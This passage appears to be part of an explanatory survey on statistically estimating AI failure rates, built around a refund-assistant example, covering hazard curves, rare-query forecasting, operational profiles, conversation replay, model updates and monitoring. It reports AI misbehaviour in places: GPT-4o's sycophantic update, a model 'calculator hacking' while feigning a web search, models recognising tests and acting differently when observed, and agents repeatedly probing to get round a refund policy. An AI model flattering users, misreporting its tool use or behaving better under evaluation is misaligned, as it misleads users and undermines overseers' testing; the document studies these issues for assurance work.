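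METR fits an S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that some mixture of constant hazards reproduces such a curve exactly whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. In Zhao's fits to METR's newer suite, nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes meet this condition. The curve alone therefore cannot show that hazards fall within tasks.

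Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two short runs would be less likely to both succeed than the long run if the hazard fell as the task went on, and more likely if it rose. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five models with the longest horizons on the original suite, the results were closer to a rising hazard.

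This is a single-author preprint, and its conclusion rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against METR's data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. On the newer suite, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. Even where the result holds, it may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

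If tasks differ as in the example with two kinds, a company deploying an agent could give it only the easy ones, provided it can tell them apart, and get 98% success at 27 minutes instead of 80%. If the hazard instead falls as each task goes on, sorting the tasks won't improve the success rate.

The shape of the curve matters even more at the success rates most businesses would want. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard based on its 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The mixture of two kinds of task gives one minute, and an S-shaped curve through METR's two figures gives seven seconds. METR states in its paper that its data are too limited to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%. An hourly failure rate calculated from an agent's 50% horizon is therefore very unreliable.

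### Per query or per answer

A failure rate "per query" is ambiguous when a system's answers to the same query vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several language models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

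That 74.0% is about 232 requests, each of which needed only one harmful answer to count. The 3.13 million answers could therefore include as few as 232 harmful ones, or 0.007% of the total. The actual share is higher if any of these requests produced more than one harmful answer, but it can't be calculated from the 74.0%.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few answers per request, but to more requests when they sampled over 1,000. For accidents in ordinary use, the relevant figure is the share of answers that are harmful, with each request weighted by how often people make it. The share of requests that ever get a harmful answer matters more if someone is willing to ask the same thing thousands of times.

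### Forecasting the worst query

Even if a test of 1,000 queries shows no failures, some of those queries were more likely to fail than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of failure and extrapolate to the query most likely to fail in a much larger deployment.

Researchers first calculate, for every test query, the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They can read the probability of one specific output directly from the model's calculations, without waiting for it to appear. Next they convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit that line and extend it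 to the size of the deployment.

Suppose one in 100 of the retailer's requests has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of causing a wrongful refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance (10^−4). For requests that are ten times rarer, the size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 requests, or ten days of trade, should therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of causing a wrongful refund. If the line describes all 100,000 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful refund among them is about 12%, far higher than for the worst request alone. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where the total risk could be high although no single query was especially dangerous.

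The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, written by another language model. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Some misses must therefore have been enormous, though mostly on probabilities too small to matter much. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

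In a more realistic but smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The researchers also tested system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and predicted how likely the worst prompt was to make a model choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. These predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

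These estimates assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but could not check it at that scale.

Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

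*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real chatbot users' prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

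In their analysis, random noise tends to push forecasts too high when ten scores are placed on the line in the usual way, which fits the pattern Jones and colleagues saw. This makes these results more worrying, because forecasts that are consistently too low must have another cause. The tail may bend upwards beyond the tested range, or the deployment may contain a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test missed.

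Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the squared error of the forecast to about a third. The training needs deployment-sized sets of inputs, so a developer must already have examples of the rare kinds of request. As with the gift-card fault, a test on ordinary requests can easily miss these kinds, and the scores of the other requests may not indicate that they exist.

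## Whether the test sample resembles real use

The first premise of the refund argument is that the 3,000 logged requests are representative of those the assistant will get after launch. Nobody can compare two distributions over every message a customer might write, so in practice testers sort demands into classes and compare the shares. The total failure probability, earlier a sum over individual demands, then becomes a sum over classes:

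total failure probability = Σ (class's share of real use) × (failure probability within the class).

Combining separate measurements in this way gives a stratified estimate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to self-driving cars, where the classes are types of traffic scenario.

Suppose the refund assistant fails on 0.0002 of routine requests and 0.01 of unusual ones, such as orders that went abroad or that a customer paid for with two cards. If 5% of requests are unusual, the total is

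0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0007,

or about seven wrongful refunds a day. If the unusual share rises to 20%, perhaps because the retailer has begun advertising abroad, the total becomes

0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0022,

and the daily number triples to about 22. The assistant has not become any worse at either kind of request.

A test in which 5% of requests are unusual gives little warning of this. Only 150 of the 3,000 requests are unusual, and handling all 150 correctly puts an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate for such requests. An assistant that fails on 1% of unusual requests has a 22% chance of handling all 150 correctly.

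### Building a profile

The standard method for building a profile comes from John Musa's 1993 article in *IEEE Software*. Engineers start with the groups of customers who buy a system, then work down through the users in each group, the modes in which they run the system and the functions they need, to individual operations. They estimate probabilities at each level and multiply them to get the probability of each operation. If 30% of the retailer's refund requests come from business customers, and 10% of those concern bulk orders, then bulk orders by businesses make up 3% of the profile.

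This works best for a product with a fixed menu of functions. People can ask a chat assistant for anything, so logs of past use are usually a better guide, though logs have gaps too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI but excluded corporate accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. A retailer that excluded conversations with attachments would miss every request that included a photo of a damaged item.

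Outsiders rarely have logs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to two public sources on what people use AI for: OpenAI's report on ChatGPT and Clio, Anthropic's system for collecting such statistics while protecting privacy. These summaries give the share of each task but not the requests themselves, so a tester can use them to weight results but has to find examples of each task elsewhere.

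### Benchmark averages and HIP-LLM

A benchmark average is also a weighted sum, but its weights depend on how many questions of each kind the benchmark happens to contain. In tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o got 91% right on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of high-school-level reading questions. These scores imply a failure rate of 13% for someone whose questions are 10% like RACE-H and 90% like BoolQ, and 41% if those shares are reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from 11% to 15%.

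HIP-LLM (short for hierarchical imprecise probability) explicitly includes the shares of use in its calculation. It also allows for an assessor's uncertainty about those shares or about what to believe before testing.

1. The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Testers count the successes in each subdomain.
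2. The model treats the success rates within a domain as draws from one shared distribution. Good results in basic Python therefore raise the estimate for data science, especially if data science has few tests. Results in one domain have no effect on another.
3. The assessor describes the shared distribution with ranges. For example, the average success rate might be between 80% and 90%, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would justify. Every combination of values within the ranges gives a different prior.
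4. A computer updates a large selection of these priors on the test results, then weights the subdomains and domains by their shares of use. An assessor who is unsure of the shares can enter them as probability distributions.
5. The assessor reports the lowest and highest results across all the priors. These form an envelope, whereas conservative Bayesian inference reports only the least favourable end.

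A simplified version with one class gives an idea of how wide the envelope can be. Suppose the retailer expects the assistant to fail on between 1% and 5% of unusual requests, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. After 150 clean results, the updated estimate for each prior is

expected rate × observations ÷ (observations + 150).

The lowest estimate is 0.17%, which comes from an expected rate of 1% given the weight of 30 observations. The highest is 2%, which comes from an expected rate of 5% given the weight of 100 observations. If unusual requests make up 20% of use, they would cause between 3 and 40 wrongful refunds a day.

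The published experiments are only weak support for the method. The researchers took the weights from the sizes of four benchmarks, which they acknowledge are a stand-in for data on real use. GPT-4o ranks second of the four models overall, but the paper's own scores and weights would put it last, at about 68%. In a simulation with large samples and a known true rate, two of HIP-LLM's three ranges for the median lie outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible. Every method in that simulation also came closer to the true rate with the wrong shares of use than with the right ones. The case for weighting by use doesn't depend on these experiments, but they leave it unclear how well HIP-LLM performs.

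The researchers also tested HIP-LLM without its restriction to fresh sessions by asking a model 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous conversation. But they represented the effect of memory only by raising the assumed success rate from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. This shows how the envelope responds to a different rate, but not how it responds when answers influence one another. The restriction also excludes agents working through a long chain of actions.

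### Correcting a sample that doesn't match

The easiest correction is reweighting, which keeps the measured failure rate for each class of request and replaces the test shares with those in real use. A retailer that has measured rates of 0.0002 for ordinary requests and 0.01 for unusual ones can calculate the overall rate of 0.0022 for a 20% unusual share without running new tests. Reweighting doesn't help if the test found no failures, because the estimate is zero whatever the shares. It also assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same. If unusual requests used to be mostly split payments and are now mostly foreign orders, the old figure of 0.01 may no longer apply.

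Testers can also test a rare class more heavily than its share of use and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the retailer tests 1,500 requests of each kind. The raw failure rate will be about 0.005, more than twice the true 0.0022, but weighting the two classes by their shares of use removes the bias. The weighted estimate is also more precise, with a standard error of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0016 if the retailer reweights the original test with its 150 unusual requests.

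Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual tests. It multiplies each failure by the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability in the test. Testers therefore need to know, at least approximately, how likely they were to choose each input. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers often generate driving scenarios with an optimisation algorithm, which makes that probability harder to establish. For machine-learning models, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites a method by Guerriero and colleagues that uses signs of likely misclassification to choose tests, and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

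For a clean test, Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound that holds under a new profile. At 95% confidence, the clean result rules out any combination of class failure rates that would have led to more than about three expected failures in the test. The worst remaining case puts all three in the class that the test neglected most relative to its new share. If class i has share pᵢ in the new profile and had nᵢ tests, then

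bound = 3 × (largest value of pᵢ ÷ nᵢ).

For the refund assistant with a 20% unusual share, unusual requests are the neglected class, and the bound is 3 × 0.2 ÷ 150 = 0.004. That is four times the original bound and corresponds to up to 40 wrongful refunds a day. To bring the bound back to 0.001, the retailer needs 450 more clean results on unusual requests, which makes the test only 15% larger. An assistant that fails on 1% of unusual requests would almost certainly fail at least once in those 450.

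In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a class with six tests became common and the bound rose to 0.04. Another 300 clean tests on that class lower the bound to 0.0022. Testers who know less about the profile need more tests. A retailer that knows only that no class will exceed 20% of use needs about 600 clean requests in every class, or 30,000 in total if there are fifty classes.

For conventional software, engineers can see which parts of the code a test rarely ran. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* adjusts the bound on the failure rate according to how often each segment of code runs. In one example, a program has two branches of equal length, and 99% of the test runs went down one branch. If real use splits evenly between the two, the bound rises about 17-fold. The calculation assumes that each fault sits in a single segment and causes failures in proportion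 to how often that segment runs. The method is little help with a language model, which runs much the same code whatever the customer writes.

Simulation can supply situations that are rare or dangerous in real use, but the simulated failure rate may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the difference. In their illustration, a self-driving car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. The results give only 83% confidence, so the engineers improve the simulator until it meets the requirement.

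They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, find near misses in 2.83%, and widen the interval by two percentage points on each side to allow for the simulator's error. This gives an interval for the real rate of 0.7% to 5.0%, with 90% confidence. But the 500 road scenarios alone gave a narrower interval, 1.8% to 5.0%, with 95% confidence. The simulation would need a much smaller permitted difference to add anything useful, and showing that the simulator meets it takes more road tests.

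None of these repairs helps when a class of requests is missing from the sample. There is no measured failure rate to reweight, testers cannot oversample requests they don't know about, and a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. In Bishop and Povyakalo's analysis, the system could fail on every request in an untested class. If the retailer knows that 1% of future requests will be of a kind it never tested, it has to allow for 100 wrongful refunds a day from those requests alone.

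If the sample comes from the operational profile, any particular class of requests that doesn't appear in a sample of 3,000 probably makes up less than one in a thousand requests in real use. This inference doesn't hold if the class is missing because someone filtered it out of the logs, or because customers could not yet make such requests when the logs were recorded.

### Replaying real conversations before release

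AI developers can get close to a representative sample by reusing conversations from an earlier model. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

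The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They compared the results with OpenAI's usual test on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. On the full set of categories, some of which the challenging prompts don't cover, replaying conversations was right 84% of the time.

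The replay's forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but overall they did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. The assumption was already accurate for many categories because their rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer for eight. This is still useful evidence, because developers mostly need a forecast when something has changed.

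The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were now the same, any remaining difference from its real rates had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The unrepresentative part of the test was therefore the tools and software around the model, while the conversations resembled real use reasonably well.

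Researchers outside the company can do the same with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Few people used chatbots as agents when WildChat was collected, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

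Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. The method also can't reveal failures that arise only when a new model gains abilities or tools that the old conversations never involved.

### Models that recognise a test

A test with the right mix of requests can still be unrepresentative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose the retailer copies real refund requests but attaches them to invented orders with round prices and consecutive order numbers. The assistant classifies 90% of the test requests and 5% of real requests as tests. It fails on 0.0001 of the requests it classifies as tests and 0.002 of the others. The test will show a failure rate of about 0.0003, while the rate in real use is about 0.0019, more than six times higher.

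Models can often tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests. On all three of the researchers' measures of test recognition, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

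A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when openly available models wrote that they were being tested, this had little effect on their answers. It also cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were observed.

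Most of this research concerns harmful or deceptive behaviour, which a model can avoid by being more cautious. Recognising a test is less likely to help an assistant that misreads a delivery date, but it could help one that sometimes skips a tedious check of the order history.

In principle, the retailer could treat requests the assistant recognised as tests and requests it didn't as two classes, and reweight them. But it would first have to know which requests the assistant had recognised, and the assistant's written reasoning may not reveal that. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counts of how often models mention a test may be unreliable, and cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training can make them behave more safely even if they never mention it.

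### Agents that leave the sampled distribution

An agent's own actions affect what it encounters next. If the refund assistant can search order records and contact the courier, a request that starts in the usual way can lead to situations that no log contains. Suppose a clerk tries one or two ways of resolving a difficult case and then passes it to a manager, while an agent tries 200. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting round the refund policy, the agent has about a 2% chance of getting round it in that case. The clerks' logs would contain almost no examples of this, even if the customer requests in them were perfectly representative.

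Replaying an old agent's work has the same weakness, because the log contains no results for commands that the old agent never ran. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the missing results for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to some services. A second model then compared real and simulated continuations, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it did so 11.6% of the time.

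The further the new agent departs from the old agent's route, the less useful the original record is, so the simulation has the least information when an unusual route matters most. Running the new agent on live systems would give accurate answers, but it could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

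## Whether the system and its use stay the same

The second premise of the refund argument, stationarity, is that the assistant and its operational profile stay the same from the test onwards, and so does its probability of failure. A change in either the assistant or the profile can make the test result obsolete. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, think the premise may well hold for a self-driving truck in a mine, whose owners avoid altering anything critical. They don't think it holds for self-driving cars for the public, because manufacturers upgrade them too often.

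### How a failure rate changes

Four kinds of change matter for the refund assistant.

- The supplier replaces the model, or the retailer edits its instructions. This can alter the chance of failure even on requests that nobody meant to affect.
- The supplier changes the hardware or software that runs the model, while the model itself stays the same.
- Customers change what they ask for, partly because the assistant works. If refunds become quick and painless, people will claim in cases where they used to not bother.
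- The world changes, so that answers which used to be right become wrong. Suppose the retailer shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update the policy text that the assistant consults. If 2% of requests concern orders between 31 and 60 days old, the assistant will grant 200 wrongful refunds a day, although neither it nor its customers have changed.

A system's success can also change how closely people supervise it. Zhao and colleagues expect that better driving software will make human drivers worse at taking over, because they will trust the car more and pay less attention. The software may then fail less often while the car and driver together have more accidents.

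An agent that keeps a memory can also change as it is used. Suppose the assistant accepts a late return from a customer who was in hospital, but records only that late returns are acceptable. It will then grant refunds that it would have refused on its first day. Each copy builds up its own history, so testing a fresh copy measures only how the assistant starts out. Pan and colleagues describe agents whose behaviour depends on stored task records, permissions and credentials, and systems that turn experience into lasting changes to their own parameters. They want developers to treat each such change as a new version and requalify it. The rule is sound, but developers can't complete 3,000 failure-free tests after every note when an assistant writes fifty a day.

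### Two cases from 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to all users, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. Users had three different configurations of "GPT-4o" in less than a week.

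According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Results looked good on most of the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI does not report how often the fault occurred, so readers cannot calculate from its account how much worse the update was.

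According to the same account, people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier. A sample of conversations from early 2024 would have contained too few of the requests for which flattery is most dangerous.

The second case involved no new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August its systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was shared between servers made this misrouting more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, depending on factors such as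 how many requests the machine was processing together and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

These are percentages of requests that were misrouted, not of requests that got bad answers. Suppose the retailer's assistant fails on 0.05% of correctly routed requests and 1% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% misrouted, the retailer would expect about six wrongful refunds a day instead of five. If the misrouted share had stayed at 16% all day, it would expect about 20. The share also varied by supplier, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Some users had far more trouble than others because later messages in an exchange tended to go to the same wrong server.

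Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025) mentions another such episode, in which earlier serving bugs affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours.

A replacement model sometimes behaves much like the old one. For nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of 1.5 of its predecessor's, so the old measurements were still a fair guide. But it is hard to predict which rates will stay this close.

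### What old tests are worth after an update

Suppose the retailer has 3,000 clean requests on the old version when the supplier releases a new one. Discarding the old results is safe, but with five major updates a year, as GPT-4o had in its first year, the retailer would have to check 15,000 requests a year. Keeping all the old results assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the retailer wants to find out.

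Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to new versions of a system. The assessor states two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.0001 and 95% confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. These beliefs limit the possible joint priors, which assign probabilities to pairs of failure rates, one for each version. From these, the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed, which in this example is that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.001.

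That prior puts all its weight on three pairs. After 3,000 clean requests on the old version and none yet on the new one, taking zero as the lowest possible rate, the weights are:

- both versions at 0.0001: 0.85 × 0.9999^3000 = 0.630
- both versions just above 0.001: 0.10 × 0.999^3000 = 0.005
- the old version perfect and the new one just above 0.001: 0.05 × 1 = 0.050

The confidence in the claim is 0.630 divided by the total of 0.685, or 92%. To reach 95%, the retailer needs 562 clean requests on the new version.

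| Confidence that the update did no harm | Confidence in 0.001 after 3,000 clean old requests | New clean requests then needed for 95% | Confidence in 0.001 after 30,000 clean old requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 0 | 82% |
| 95% | 92% | 562 | 46% |
| 80% | 72% | 2,240 | 15% |

With only 80% confidence in the update, the retailer needs more than the 830 tests that would be enough if it could directly defend a 90% belief about the new version. Zhao and colleagues find that doubt also increases the testing needed for self-driving cars. Given 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, a 1% doubt about whether a second city is as safe requires another 19 million miles of testing there, and a 20% doubt requires 170 million.

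In the last column, ten times as much clean evidence about the old version surprisingly reduces confidence in the new one. An old version with a failure rate of 0.0001 would probably have failed about three times in 30,000 requests, so a clean record that long makes the pair in which the old version was perfect and the update made things worse more likely.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this effect by requiring a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, *whatever the old version's true failure rate*. If the assessor also holds the 90% belief about each version separately, every clean request on the old version raises confidence in the new one. As the old record grows, that confidence approaches 95%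 without any new tests.

The clearest way to justify a claim of unconditional improvement is to show that the new version fails only on requests where the old version also failed. Adding an independent checker that can only block refunds meets this condition, because the checker cannot cause a wrongful refund.

An update can lower the failure rate but add a fault. Suppose it repairs the gift-card fault, which affected 4 in 10,000 requests, but makes the assistant wrongly grant every refund request for an order that arrived in two parcels, and these are 1 in 10,000 requests. The failure rate falls from 0.0004 to 0.0001, so the belief that the update did no harm on average is true, and so is the conclusion about 0.001.

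However, the update is not an unconditional improvement. The new version has a fault that causes failures at a rate of 0.0001, regardless of the old version's failure rate. It is therefore an improvement only if the old version failed more often than that, and a long record without failures is evidence that it didn't. The belief in improvement also holds only for one operational profile. For a retailer that takes no gift cards and splits 5% of its orders between parcels, the same update raises the failure rate from zero to 0.05.

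Retraining a language model can change its answer to any request, so I doubt that a supplier could often show that an update adds no new failures. It would have to rely on its record of past updates instead. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of updates do no harm, it would need 59 harmless updates in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That would take almost 12 years at five updates a year. OpenAI would have had to restart its count in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

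Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that evidence from operating a system before a change can contribute substantially to predicting its reliability after it when the new version has little record of its own. How much it contributes depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

### Increasing use as the record grows

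A retailer that can't test a system enough before launch could start with a few customers and add more as the system runs longer without a failure. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping, and calculate how far use can safely expand at each stage.

They start from a probability P that the system has no relevant fault at all, and so will never fail. If it does have a fault, with failure rate q, then after n clean demands

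chance of a failure in the next k·n demands = (1 − P) · [(1 − q)^n − (1 − q)^((k+1)n)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)^n].

Since q is unknown, the method uses the value that makes this chance largest. A fault with a much higher rate would probably have appeared already, and one with a much lower rate would probably not appear in the next stage either.

With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the chance of a failure in the next stage is at most 4.8%. A retailer that is 92% sure its system is faultless can therefore handle five times as many requests as it already has and be 95% confident that none will fail. After 3,000 clean requests, it can accept 15,000 more, or a day and a half of full trade. If those are also clean, the total is 18,000, and the next stage can be 90,000 requests, or nine days. The stage after that can last 54 days. Under the retailer's belief, the chance of any failure ever is at most 8%,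 however many stages there are.

If the number of users is growing, the same number of requests takes less time. For a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month, a factor of five in distance becomes a factor of √6 − 1, or about 1.45, in time. One year without a failure then supports a claim about roughly the next year and a half, instead of the next five years.

Predicting further ahead requires a stronger initial belief that the system is faultless. At 95% confidence, a 50% belief supports a prediction for only a fifth as many future demands as past ones. An equal number of future demands requires an 82% belief, and a hundred times as many requires about 95%, which is the confidence the retailer was trying to establish. If the initial belief is too optimistic, the first customers bear the risk.

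Few people would claim to be 92% sure that a language model will never wrongly grant a refund. Bishop and colleagues accept that such a belief is plausible mainly for very simple systems, and suggest replacing it with confidence that the failure rate is below some low bound. The method must then allow for the true rate being as high as that bound. With a bound of 0.0001, it can never give 95% confidence that more than 513 further requests, about 74 minutes of trade, will pass without a failure, however many have already done so. To predict further ahead with that confidence, the developer must find other evidence for a smaller bound.

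The gift-card example shows how bootstrapping can mislead. The old assistant had a 30% chance of handling 3,000 requests without a failure. After that, a retailer with the 92% belief would have put the chance of another 15,000 clean requests at 95%, when the true chance was 0.25%. The update raises the true chance to 22%, still far below 95%, because bootstrapping needs a system without faults and this update replaced one fault with another. Bishop and colleagues would let a developer count a clean record from before an update toward the updated system only after a convincing demonstration that the change did not reduce safety.

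The argument also no longer applies after a single failure, since that proves the system has a fault. This rule is reasonable when the target failure rate is so low that an early failure would be alarming. It is too strict for a retailer that can tolerate one wrongful refund in 10,000 requests, because an assistant that exactly meets this target has a 50% chance of failing within its first 7,000 requests.

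### Monitoring for a changed rate

A retailer can also watch for changes after launch. Suppose its assistant makes one wrongful refund a day on average, and some change doubles this to two. One day's count is weak evidence of the change, since about a quarter of days have two or more wrongful refunds even at the old rate. A longer period separates the two rates better, because over D days the expected counts are D and 2D, while the random variation in each grows only with the square root of D.

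If failures are independent and staff notice all of them, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The shortest period that keeps both kinds of error to 5% is 17 days, with an alarm at 25 or more wrongful refunds:

- at one a day, the retailer expects 17, and the chance of a false alarm is 4%
- at two a day, it expects 34, and the chance of an alarm is 95%.

By then it will have paid about 17 more wrongful refunds than usual. Larger changes show up much sooner. If the rate rises to ten a day, an alarm set at four wrongful refunds a day has a 99% chance of catching the change on the first day, and it gives a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days.

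Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection, which uses each observation as it arrives. In a simple sequential test, the retailer keeps a score, adding 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) for every wrongful refund and subtracting 1 for every day. It concludes that the rate is two a day if the score reaches 2.94, and one a day if it falls to −2.94. These thresholds give error rates of about 5%, and the test takes about eight days on average when the true rate is two a day. Real monitoring is harder because the change can come at any time, and a score kept for long enough will eventually give a false alarm.

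The 17-day test needs the same number of failures however rare they are, so it takes longer when failures are rarer. If the assistant fails once in a million requests, the retailer expects one failure every 100 days. Detecting a doubling then takes 1,700 days, or more than four and a half years, and about 34 failures will have happened by the end. A month without failures rules out only rates above about one failure every ten days, which is ten times the original rate. If even one failure would be a disaster, the retailer may not learn that the rate has risen until a disaster has happened.

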